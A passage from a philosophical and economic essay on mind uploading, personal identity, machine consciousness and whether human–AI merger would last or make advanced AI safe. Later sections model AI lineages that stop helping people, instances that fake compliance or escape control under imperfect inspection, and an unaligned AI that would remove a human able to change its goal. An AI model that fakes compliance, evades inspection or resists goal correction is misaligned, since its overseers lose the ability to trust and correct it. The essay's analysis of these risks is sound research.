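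A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees, so the doctors kill Dave a little at a time. Chalmers replies that the brain replaces its own matter over the years, and nobody thinks this is gradually killing us. But the brain replaces living matter with living matter, so anyone who thinks survival depends on living matter can treat the two cases differently.

On the animal account, a scan that destroys the brain kills the person. Supporters of the psychological account disagree about whether the person survives, because a scan may not be the right kind of cause for the later mental states. Sydney Shoemaker thought a person could survive having their mental states copied into another brain, and Peter Unger thought they could not. Chalmers argues for survival by imagining Dave's gradual replacement happening faster. If Dave survives when it takes 100 months, he should also survive when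 it takes hours, minutes or seconds, and an instant scan is only slightly faster than that. Opponents can reply that Dave survived because he passed through half-replaced stages, which an instant scan skips. Similarly, a ship seems to remain the same ship when its owners replace its planks one by one, but a copy built in another yard does not seem to be the same ship.

The best argument that a destructive scan kills the person comes from considering a scan that leaves the original alive. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. BioDave will naturally go home to Dave's house and friends, and regard DigiDave as a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

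Defenders of the psychological account have several answers, each with a drawback. Some say that people survive only if they have a single successor, so a painless scan that left the body untouched would kill the person by creating a second successor. Others say that the closest successor is the survivor, so DigiDave's identity depends on what happens to someone else. A few say that two people shared Dave's body all along and the scan merely separated them.

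| Account | Gradual replacement, as in Moravec's story | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same living body | The patient dies with the body | The patient dies | The original survives, and the upload is someone new |
| Same psychology | The patient survives | The patient survives if a scan is the right kind of cause | Disputed, since both have a claim |
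| No further fact | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues twice |

The choice of account also determines whether a population that uploads itself has merged with its machines, as the psychological account implies, or has gradually died out as its members volunteered for uploading, as the animal account implies. On the animal account, the outcome is close to succession, because the population leaves behind machines with memories of being human.

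### Parfit on what matters

Parfit reached his view partly by imagining operations in which doctors replace some proportion of a person's cells, all at once, with exact duplicates. If they replace 1 per cent, the person who wakes up is clearly the patient, but if they replace 100 per cent, most people would call the result a replica. If there must always be a yes or no answer to whether the patient survives, then somewhere in between, perhaps at 49 per cent, replacing a few more cells decides whether the patient lives or dies. Parfit found this incredible, and added that nobody could ever find the critical percentage, because the person who woke up would believe they were the patient in every case.

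He compared the question to asking whether a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules is the old club or a new one just like it. A person who knew all the details and still insisted on an answer would not understand what clubs are.

Parfit used a case from the philosopher David Wiggins to show that identity is not what we should care about. In this case, surgeons divide a brain and put the halves into two bodies. Each of the resulting people has the original's memories and character. They cannot both be the original, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim. So the original no longer exists. Yet if only one half had survived, we would say that the patient had survived, so it is odd to count the survival of both halves as a death.

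*What Matters in Survival* gives the formula PI = R + U. Personal identity (PI) consists of psychological continuity (R) plus uniqueness (U), which means that only one future person is continuous in that way. Uniqueness depends on whether somebody else exists, and makes no important difference to the nature of the patient's relation to either successor. If so, nearly all the value of survival must lie in R.

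Parfit's view may reassure people who fear being scanned, since it implies that an upload could have everything worth wanting even if it was not strictly them. But the reassurance is limited, because Parfit thought that nobody ever has the special kind of survival people hope for. He concluded that ordinary survival is "about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica". Some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, still argue that identity matters.

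Chalmers also points out that if Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, it is unclear who owns Dave's house. Moravec thinks that if a machine makes two copies of someone and immediately destroys one, nobody has died, because the same pattern continues in the other. But if both copies live for a year first, he thinks they have become different people and destroying either is murder. He regards any remaining fear of death in someone with a recent backup as a leftover from evolution.

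### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks the fear is justified. Her essay *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) retells a scene from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up healthy, but when the doctor tells him he can come out of the scanner, he realises he is still the man with the tumour. The android will have his name and property, and he will live out his days in a colony on the Moon.

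If having the right pattern were enough, Jake and the android would be the same person, which they plainly are not. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person trace a continuous path through space and time. Jake meets it when he walks out of the laboratory, but the android does not, because it appears in a different place. With that requirement, however, nobody could survive by being scanned. She concludes that people who accept the pattern view should expect some so-called enhancements to kill them.

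Schneider means this argument to exclude every kind of uploading. It is strong against scanning but much weaker against gradual replacement inside the skull, where nothing jumps from one place to another. Even in Moravec's imagined operation, a cable joins the brain to the computer throughout, and the patient's mind is spread across both for a time.

Schneider also doubts that people would survive a long series of improvements. Someone might add a chip for memory, then another to connect to the internet. She asks in *The Future of the Mind* at what point the result would no longer be that person. "Not the same person" can mean that someone has changed greatly or that they no longer exist. A man who comes back from a war a different person has still come back, and a child who becomes an adult with different beliefs, abilities and desires has not died. Chalmers thinks that someone could survive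 even a complete redesign of their mind if each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Schneider needs a reason to think that adding chips would end a person's life and not merely change it, and the most likely one is that the chips might not be conscious.

### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

Nobody knows how a lump of neurons has experiences or how a silicon chip could, and Chalmers sees no principled difference that would favour the neurons. He first set out his main argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience.

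The argument assumes that engineers can make a part that gives the same outputs as a neuron for the same inputs. Chalmers accepts that this may be false. If neurons do something that no computation can reproduce, no chip can replace them.

Replacing neurons with such parts leaves the brain's pattern of causes and effects unchanged, so the patient behaves as he would have without the replacement. If he used to say that he was conscious, he will keep saying so as every neuron is replaced.

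If he is not conscious at the end, however, his experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded. A sudden stop would mean that one replacement took him from vivid experience to none. If that part was large, the surgeon could have replaced it in ten smaller pieces, and we could ask whether replacing each piece ended his experience. If we kept dividing the pieces, a full mental life would eventually have to depend on one neuron or part of one, and Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such an arbitrary break.

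Fading seems more natural, but suppose the original man is watching a basketball game with bright red and yellow uniforms and a roaring crowd. Halfway through the replacement, he might see only pale pink and murky brown and hear a distant rumble. Yet he would still describe the colours as brilliant and the crowd as deafening, and sincerely believe it. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a rational, attentive and conscious person with nothing wrong with him could be so mistaken about his own experience.

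If experience neither stops nor fades, the fully replaced brain is conscious. Chalmers extends the reasoning to argue that its experiences would also be the same as those of the original brain. If silicon produced different colour experiences, a person could switch between a neural circuit and its silicon replacement and have their colours change back and forth without noticing, which he finds implausible. Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation and not on its material. He accepts that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but thinks a simulated brain would be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer.

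### Objections from introspection and living tissue

Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects the argument because it depends heavily on people's ability to notice their own experiences. He sees nothing absurd in supposing that people would miss a real change in experience when they introspect, if the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front are exactly the same.

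Some real people are badly wrong about what they see. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers can reply that something is wrong with these patients, whereas the man at the basketball game has a brain that works as well as it ever did. Ned Block, who favours a biological theory of consciousness, objects that this begs the question. If the man's reports about his experience are wildly false, something has gone wrong with him, even if every signal in his brain arrives on time.

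*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) gives those who think consciousness requires living tissue a reply that doesn't require the patient to be badly mistaken about his own experience. Suppose someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. It remains just as much a statue of Aristotle throughout, but at some point it becomes unclear whether it is still a bronze statue. Similarly, if an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, then halfway through the gradual replacement of his neurons it may be unclear whether the patient's head still contains a brain. There would then be no definite answer to whether he has a bright experience or none, but he would not be mistaking a dim experience for a bright one.

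Mogensen's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers doubts. Mogensen replies that life developed by small steps from single cells to human beings, so it is hard to believe in a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures. The second is that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Without this assumption, replacing only a patient's neurons for vision would leave the patient definitely conscious but without visual experience, and unaware of the loss. Chalmers accepts something like this second assumption.

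Mogensen offers another comparison for people who insist on a sharp line between being conscious and not. Someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing fades and then disappears, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow to the end. An experience might likewise stay vivid until the tissue carrying it was too depleted to support any experience, and then vanish. This shows that people who tie experience to living tissue can accept every step of the operation without contradicting themselves, though none of it is evidence that silicon cannot be conscious.

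### Objections from the hardware

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a different objection. The theory ties consciousness to how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, whatever program they are running. An ordinary processor sends its work through shared circuits in a long series of small steps. On this theory, it would have hardly any consciousness, even while running a perfect emulation of a human brain. A machine whose chips affected one another as the brain's neurons did might have as much consciousness as the brain.

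A person's survival would then depend on an engineering detail. If the theory is right, a surgeon who replaced every neuron with a separate chip might preserve the patient, while Moravec's surgeon, who moves everything onto one computer, would destroy him. Chalmers thinks it makes no difference whether the replacement parts sit in the skull or run as processes on a computer linked to the brain.

Supporters of Chalmers can reply that this patient, too, would lose his experiences without noticing, so the theory again faces the problem of fading experiences. Its mathematics also has the odd implication that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could be more conscious than any human being while doing nothing useful. The theory's defenders accept both consequences, so this dispute also depends on how much to trust introspection and intuition.

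If the objection about hardware structure is right, a spacefaring civilisation could build a different kind of computer. If living tissue is required, its travellers would have to take some along and keep it alive, and they would lose most of the advantages that machines have in space.

### Why a civilisation cannot just ask

Asking uploaded people whether they are conscious and whether they are still themselves would not settle either question. An accurate emulation would say yes to both, because its answers would come from processes copied from a human brain, and that brain would have said yes. It would give the same answers whether or not it had any experiences, and whether or not it was the original person.

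Probability theory shows how little such an answer is worth. The odds that an emulation is conscious, after hearing its report, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio

P(it says yes, if conscious) / P(it says yes, if not conscious).

For a perfect emulation, both probabilities equal the chance that the original would have said yes, so the ratio is 1. Someone who thought the odds were even before the interview should still think so afterwards, however many more interviews follow.

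A person's sincere belief that they are the original does not help show that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that makes a perfect duplicate of whoever steps into it. Two people then wake up in identical boxes with the same memories. Both believe they are the original, for the same reasons, and neither can check by reflection.

The patient's button in Moravec's story has the same limitation. It tests whether the model of his neurons is accurate. If it is, the rest of his brain, including the parts that decide what to report, receives the same signals whether the button connects the neurons or the model, so he would report no difference even if he were losing his experiences.

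An emulation that said it was not conscious would be more interesting than one that said yes, because its answer would differ from its original's. Unfortunately, engineers would probably treat that answer as a fault. Moravec's surgeon adjusts each model until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly, and engineers who followed a similar policy for whole minds would remove any emulation that said it felt nothing.

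Doubts about whether an emulation is conscious can be pushed too far, since nobody can directly observe another person's experiences either. But other people resemble us in tissue, origins and behaviour, so we can accept that they are conscious without knowing which of these matters. An emulation would not share all of these, so we would need to know which one matters.

Some machines might give the same answers on even weaker grounds. Moravec also imagined a computer, worn like a pair of glasses, that watches its owner for most of a lifetime and learns to predict every move. It can soon fool the owner's friends on the phone, and when the owner dies it takes over in a mechanical body. Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think such a mimic is conscious, because it need not work as the owner's brain did. Yet it would claim to be the owner, as an emulation would, and friends could not tell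 it from an emulation by talking to it.

Even so, Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He expects the belief that gradual uploading kills people to seem "faintly ridiculous". He is probably right that opinion would shift this way, but it would do so even if the doubters were correct.

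### What evidence could still help

A civilisation would learn more by inspecting how a machine works than by interviewing it. Engineers could check whether an upload has the same internal organisation as the brain it came from, which would at least distinguish an emulation from a mimic. They could use records of the procedure to establish which of two claimants was the original and which was manufactured. Those records would settle a person's history, but supporters of the animal and psychological accounts could agree on all of it and still disagree about who had survived. Parfit thought that some kinds of evidence could have justified belief in a separate Ego, but that very little such evidence exists.

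Research on ordinary living people could help answer the question about consciousness, because scientists have good reason to trust most of what those people report. One open question is whether seeing something requires activity across the whole brain, as Stanislas Dehaene thinks, or only local activity at the back of it, as Victor Lamme thinks. If Lamme is right, people may have experiences they cannot report, and the claim that a patient would notice his experience fading becomes less secure. If Dehaene is right, experience looks more like a single whole, as Mogensen needs to assume. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers's argument has a weakness in either case, though he allows there may be a way around it.

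Chips in living brains might provide the most direct evidence. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* quotes Schneider as suspecting that researchers can eventually learn whether microchips support consciousness, and she has proposed two tests for artificial consciousness. Any test that relies on patients' reports will be better at showing that a chip fails to support consciousness than that it succeeds. Suppose a vision chip passes every engineering check, but patients who receive it say half the world has gone blank. That would be strong evidence that the checks had missed something experience depends on. If the patients noticed nothing, that would be much weaker evidence that the chip supports consciousness, because a perfect chip would produce the same reports whether or not it did. Repeated failure to build a chip that matched a neuron would also be informative, since Chalmers's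 argument assumes that someone can build one.

Until such evidence exists, people who want to upload can only choose the method that is safe according to the most theories. Chalmers says he would be happy to undergo gradual uploading if the alternative was an increasingly slow biological life, but would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain. Gradual replacement with a separate chip for each neuron would also satisfy more theories of consciousness than a program on a shared computer. But it is the hardest method to build, and a scan of a dead brain will probably be available long before it.

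## Whether the human part would last

Even if people can survive merging with machines, the hybrids may not last. Dick gives them at most 900 years before fully artificial minds take over. The usual reason for expecting such a takeover is that hybrids would have to compete with pure machines, which need no resources for a human part.

### The argument from competition

The case against lasting hybrids has four premises:

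1. Hybrids and pure machines compete for the same energy, materials and territory.
2. A human part costs something to keep, whether it is a living brain or an emulation of one.
3. As machines improve, the human part adds less and less, and eventually less than it costs.
4. Nothing stops the competition.

If all four are true, lineages without a human part grow faster, and selection eventually leaves almost nothing else. The difference in growth can be tiny. Suppose a hybrid lineage grows by 2.0 per cent a year and a machine lineage by 2.1 per cent, both compounding continuously. If they start out equal, the machines lead after t years by a factor of

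e^(0.021t) / e^(0.020t) = e^(0.001t).

After a century the lead is about 10 per cent, which few people would worry about. After 1,000 years it is a factor of 2.7, and after 10,000 years it is a factor of about 22,000 (e^10).

The number of hybrids in this example never falls. But no lineage could grow by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, because it would multiply by about 10^87, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. After 10,000 years, even a civilisation spreading in all directions at nearly the speed of light would be adding only 0.03 per cent a year to its territory. Both lineages would soon run short of room, and the number of hybrids would then fall along with their share. If a fixed supply of resources supports ten billion beings, initially half of each kind, the same small advantage leaves about 450,000 hybrids after 10,000 years.

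Hybrids could also disappear without being outcompeted. If 0.1 per cent of them chose each year to give up their human part, and nobody ever went back, only one in 22,000 would still have it after 10,000 years.

### What selection might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to minds that can copy and edit themselves. In one of his scenarios, uploaded people hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do it better, until the economy is full of highly capable machinery and perhaps nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but spend all their time working, because humour, play, art and love no longer help anyone to reproduce. Bostrom presented both as possibilities rather than forecasts. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which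 kinds of mind did well.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, worked out in much more detail what competition would do to emulations. An employer could train one emulation and copy it a million times. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware once companies have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he compares this to Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that wages sink to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

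Most of the wages would go to copies of the 1,000 or so most productive originals. Short-lived copies would do most of the work, and many would exist for about an hour before ending or retiring. So the human line would continue, but it would descend from very few people.

Hanson still expects a good deal of human nature to survive. Brains are too complicated for engineers to rearrange much, and emulations would be unlikely to lose any major human ability completely. They would be more likely to lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life, embody shared standards, or are shared with most mammals.

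This forecast depends on an assumption about timing that now looks wrong. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrived, leaving plenty of work for emulations, but capable AI has come first. An emulation also has to run a whole brain to do any job, so an emulated accountant would use computing power on neurons that accounting doesn't need, such as those that recognise her mother's face. The pressure that Hanson describes among emulations could therefore eliminate them altogether.

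His account also includes little about the very long term. He guesses that the age of emulations would last only a year or two of calendar time, because the economy would double in less than a month. At one doubling a month, a lineage that grew 5 per cent more slowly than its rival would be 22,000 times smaller after about 24 years.

### Competition between firms and states

People could also lose their place in a mixed society without any lineage out-reproducing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people to run. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A woman can buy a cup of coffee mainly because somebody needs her work and pays her for it.

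If AI can do that work better, companies that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than those that don't. Fewer people will train for jobs that a machine may soon do, which makes the machine more necessary. A government funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. All of this can happen without an AI plotting against anyone. Kulveit, quoted in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026), says the process "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme".

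Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people get richer while their share of wealth and decision-making shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

The argument covers the direction of the incentives but not how fast they would act. Governments do not ignore pensioners, even though they live without working, but pensioners can vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire too. Neither condition need hold if AI supported people instead. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a merged society would gradually separate, because the machines would no longer depend on the people.

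### Lo and Zhao's model

Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tested this idea with a mathematical model and found that dependence is not enough.

The model's population consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share the same training form a lineage, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. In each generation, an instance either does something useful for people, which uses a fraction c of its resources, or uses all its resources to make more instances. The proportion of instances that help, f, differs between lineages and passes from one generation to the next.

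In a normal generation, helping is a loss unless people reward it. But with probability p, a shock such as a fault in shared software hits the whole lineage, and its instances must be restored before they can reproduce. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their support. The lineage may also be able to restore itself. Let h_H be the number of offspring that human restoration makes possible, h_A the number that self-restoration makes possible, and m the number that a selfish instance leaves in a normal generation.

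Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Without rewards in normal times, that average is

p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)].

The value of f that maximises it is

f = p/c − (1 − p)[(1 − s) + h_A/h_H] / (2s − 1),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one.

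Helping works like insurance. Suppose shocks come in 5 per cent of generations, helping costs 10 per cent, people direct their support perfectly and the AI cannot restore itself. A wholly selfish lineage dies out at the first shock, while a wholly helpful one pays too much in normal times. Selection favours a lineage in which half the instances help. The formula gives these shares for less favourable conditions:

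| Accuracy of human support (s) | AI cannot restore itself | AI has a quarter of human restoring capacity | AI has half of human restoring capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% help | 26% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% | None |
| 80% | 18% | None | None |
| 70% | None | None | None |

If people's accuracy is below about 74 per cent, selection favours no helping at all, even in an AI that depends on them completely. Once the AI's own capacity reaches about 53 per cent of theirs, selection favours no helping however accurate people are. If shocks come in only 2 per cent of generations, the accuracy threshold rises to about 86 per cent and the capacity threshold falls to about 20 per cent.

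Accuracy matters so much because a general benefit to humanity also benefits every rival lineage. An AI that makes people healthier and richer bears the whole burden of doing so, while its selfish competitors can also use the support those people provide. Rewards in normal times can solve this problem if the advantage they give helpful instances at least offsets the burden of helping. Selection then favours a lineage in which every instance helps.

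Both conditions can weaken over time. Investing in its own repair may come to protect a lineage better than helping people does. A growing AI population may spread limited human support too thinly. Directing support accurately also takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still benefit, so those who do may die out or give up.

Even when selection favours some helping, people may need more. In the model, the human growth rate is

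(rate without AI) + (AI's influence) × [fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋],

where β₊ measures the good done by helpful activity and β₋ the harm done by selfish activity. AI's influence rises as it becomes more numerous relative to people. If the good and the harm are equally strong and that influence has no upper limit, people need at least half of AI activity to be helpful. With 90 per cent accuracy and an AI that has a quarter of their restoring capacity, they get 8 per cent. If the AI can also outgrow them without their support, the human population falls towards zero.

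An AI that cannot restore itself at all is less dangerous because people become less able to rescue it as they decline, and the next shocks then cut the AI back until people recover. Between these cases, the outcome can depend on luck. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, the helpful share reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early shocks helped people by slowing the AI down.

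Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. With no rewards and no self-restoration, selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of an instance's normal output raised this to 36 per cent. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because nobody knows the true ranges.

The model simplifies people even more than it simplifies AI. It has no governments or companies, and a single equation represents every effect AI might have on the size of the human population. It also has no AI that reasons about its situation and plans around it. The model mostly assumes that each AI population has already reached the mixture that selection favours, although getting close took between 12 and 45 human generations in some simulations.

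For the question of merger, the biggest omission is any joining of humans and AI, which stay separate throughout. If each AI could reproduce only together with its person, roughly as mitochondria do with their cell, helping that person would also help the AI's lineage, and nobody would have to judge which AI deserved support. That would deal with the problem of accuracy but not the problem of independence, because an AI that became able to reproduce alone could still gain by leaving.

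### What people add to an AI

Researchers have tested whether a person adds anything to a capable AI, at least in today's kinds of work. Answering this requires comparing a person working with an AI to the AI working alone. Most experiments compare the pair only with an unaided person, and almost any useful tool would help that person.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample at each stage. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse by 0.35 than the better of the two working alone. If scores follow a bell curve,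 the average pair would rank at about the 36th percentile of its better member's scores.

That comparison slightly favours the better member, because luck partly determines which one scores higher. The experiments also varied widely, though leaving out the outliers reduced the shortfall only to 0.20.

An earlier analysis by the same researchers, covering 106 experiments with mostly older systems, suggests why pairs lose. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the pair beat its better member by 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, the pair 69 per cent and the person alone 55 per cent. The argument from competition depends on this pattern, because AI keeps improving and unaided people do not.

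Doctors have done somewhat better when researchers designed the collaboration carefully. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those using a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with 70 clinicians, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent when they used ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The difference between the pairs and the AI alone was not significant, so the trial provides no evidence that the doctors improved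 on the AI.

Some human-AI teams do outperform both the person and the AI. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together judged the quality of systematic reviews with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, higher than either achieved alone.

This gets harder as AI improves. Suppose an AI is right in 95 per cent of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 4 per cent of cases, and the reverse is true in 19 per cent. When they disagree, she improves the result only if she is nearly five times as likely to overrule the AI when she is right as when she is wrong. If the AI improves to 99 per cent, those shares become 0.8 and 19.8 per cent, and she has to be about 25 times as likely to overrule it when she is right.

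Assuming that humans and AIs make independent errors favours human–AI teams. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, used a standard model of confidence to show that when the partners' errors overlap beyond a certain limit, no rule for combining their answers and confidence ratings can beat the better partner. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual accuracy of 4,000 human–AI pairs at labelling images. The limit does not apply when discussion leads the partners to an answer that neither had proposed.

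The people in these studies worked with separate AI systems. A brain implant might give someone a better sense of when the machine was unsure, which would help them decide when to overrule it. A faster connection alone would not make the person's own judgement more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better when they divided the work, although this result was exploratory and does not establish the cause.

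A human part that still adds something may cost more than it adds. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if land, energy or equipment is scarce, each extra worker adds less, and wages can fall towards the cost of maintaining a worker. Once AI can do all the same work, wages can fall towards the cost of running the AI instead, which is probably lower than the cost of keeping a person alive.

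### How the human part could survive

Experiments on ordinary tasks would miss a human contribution that mattered only in emergencies. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider people who keep the ability to manage without AI. Keeping this ability slows their growth, but only they reproduce when AI fails. If AI goes through 50 generations in each human generation, with a 0.2 per cent chance of failing in each of the 50, and independence reduces people's growth by 30 per cent, selection keeps about a third of people independent.

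Hybrids might survive for a similar reason. In the growth example, a disaster every thousand years that destroyed 63 per cent of the machine lineage and spared the hybrids would cancel the machines' whole advantage. But the hybrids would have to keep going while their machinery was down. A hybrid that needs both its parts can die from the failure of either, which makes it more fragile than a pure machine. Machine lineages could also protect themselves by using several independently designed kinds of hardware.

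Coordination could stop the competition. In the growth example, a yearly levy of only 0.1 per cent on the machine lineage's holdings would remove its advantage, but making everyone pay would be hard. If a lineage with one billionth of all resources escaped the levy, it would overtake the rest in about 21,000 years. Hanson thinks that limits on copying emulations would require strong global coordination and surveillance that would be hard to manage. Stopping competition permanently would require some form of lock-in.

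Punishing selfish machines is also hard because inspectors make mistakes. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge 10 per cent of AI instances. Real compliance reduces an instance's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping control by 20 per cent. Real compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an offender's offspring. A lighter penalty does not deter selfishness, and a heavier one makes faking the better choice because honest instances are sometimes penalised by mistake. The effect of punishment can also fade quickly once enforcement ends. If helping reduces growth by 5 per cent in each AI generation and brings nothing in return, a fully helpful lineage shrinks to about 8 per cent of its former size relative to a selfish one within 50 generations.

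A rich society could afford to keep the human part. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that biological humans could live well even if wages fell to subsistence, because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Hanson likewise expects people to live like retirees, with their wealth growing rapidly even as their share of the total shrinks.

The growth example may overstate the difficulty, because it assumes that the hybrids' human parts cost them 0.1 per cent of their wealth every year, however rich they become. That would be right if every new member of the lineage came with a new human part, but a society that kept a fixed number of people at a fixed standard of living would have a fixed annual cost. If that cost started at 0.1 per cent of the society's wealth, and the wealth earned 2.1 per cent a year, the society would never fall more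 than about 5 per cent behind an otherwise identical rival with no people. It might therefore be able to afford to keep ten billion people among trillions of machines permanently.

This works only while growth continues and the owners keep what they own. When growth stops, a society that spends resources on people can lose ground to rivals that use theirs to compete. Ownership also depends on courts and police, and if machines run those, people have to rely on the machines to respect the claims of owners who no longer contribute anything. Hanson observes that we rarely kill retirees or steal from them, but that is evidence about how humans treat other humans, and machines may behave differently.

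People could also set the goals instead of doing the work. In the experiments on human–AI pairs, researchers chose the task and decided what counted as doing it well. Tests of diagnostic accuracy don't measure the contribution of someone who decides what a million machines should work towards, and employing that person would add very little to the cost of each machine.

For the human part to last, machines would have to keep pursuing the aims people gave them, which is a problem of alignment. Those aims would also have to take few resources to pursue. A lineage whose owners want gardens and string quartets will grow more slowly than one whose owners want only more machines, so selection acts on aims as well as on labour. Waiting for human decisions also slows a lineage down. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Someone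 who approves every proposal because there is no time to read it is no longer supplying any aims. A civilisation could avoid the delay by fixing its aims in advance and letting machines carry them out. Human purposes might then continue after the last human mind was gone, but machines would have succeeded humans rather than merged with them.

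## Whether merging would make advanced AI safe

A merger that lasted only a few generations might be worthwhile if it protected people while AI was overtaking them. Altman and Musk have both recommended merging for this reason, and their argument still has followers. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, quotes both men to explain moving to Conduit, which trains models to turn brain signals into text.

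### The argument for one team

In his 2017 essay, Altman reasons that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first. He expects humans and AI to then come into conflict because, like two species, both will want to be dominant on this planet and beyond, and only one can be. He would rather they form a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being. If people can't work out how to do this, he guesses that humanity will create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He leaves the method of merging open, suggesting that people might plug electrodes into their brains or just become very close friends with a chatbot.

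In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Musk argues that AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them, and that slow communication keeps it separate. Someone using a phone can send information only as fast as two thumbs can move. Musk thinks that with a fast enough link, the AI would feel like part of its user. It would serve the cortex, which handles thinking and planning, as the cortex serves the limbic system, the older structures behind drives such as hunger, fear and lust. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet it puts a great deal of effort into satisfying those drives. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, he suggests that humans might likewise supply an AI's will or purpose.

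Musk also hopes that merging will stop governments and large corporations from monopolising digital intelligence, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. He imagines billions of human–AI pairs making decisions about the future together. When Wait But Why's writer objected that computers would still think far faster than people, Musk conceded that a better link would not solve every problem but insisted that it was a step in the right direction.

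Neither man explains why joining an AI to a person would change the AI's goals. A merger would protect people only if the combined being had a single set of aims and those aims were the human's. The technology would also have to arrive before separate AI systems became too powerful to stop. Enough people would have to merge to keep those systems in check, and they would have to avoid using their new powers against one another.

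### Whose aims would win

The conflict Altman describes arises only if the AI has aims that compete with people's. An AI that wanted only what people wanted would not fight them for dominance, so they would be safe without merging. If the AI has competing aims, merging gives it a connection to the human brain. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned, or at least does not pursue one goal as far as it can. An AI that did would have a reason to get rid of anyone able to change its goal, and the nearest such person would be a human partner with real control.

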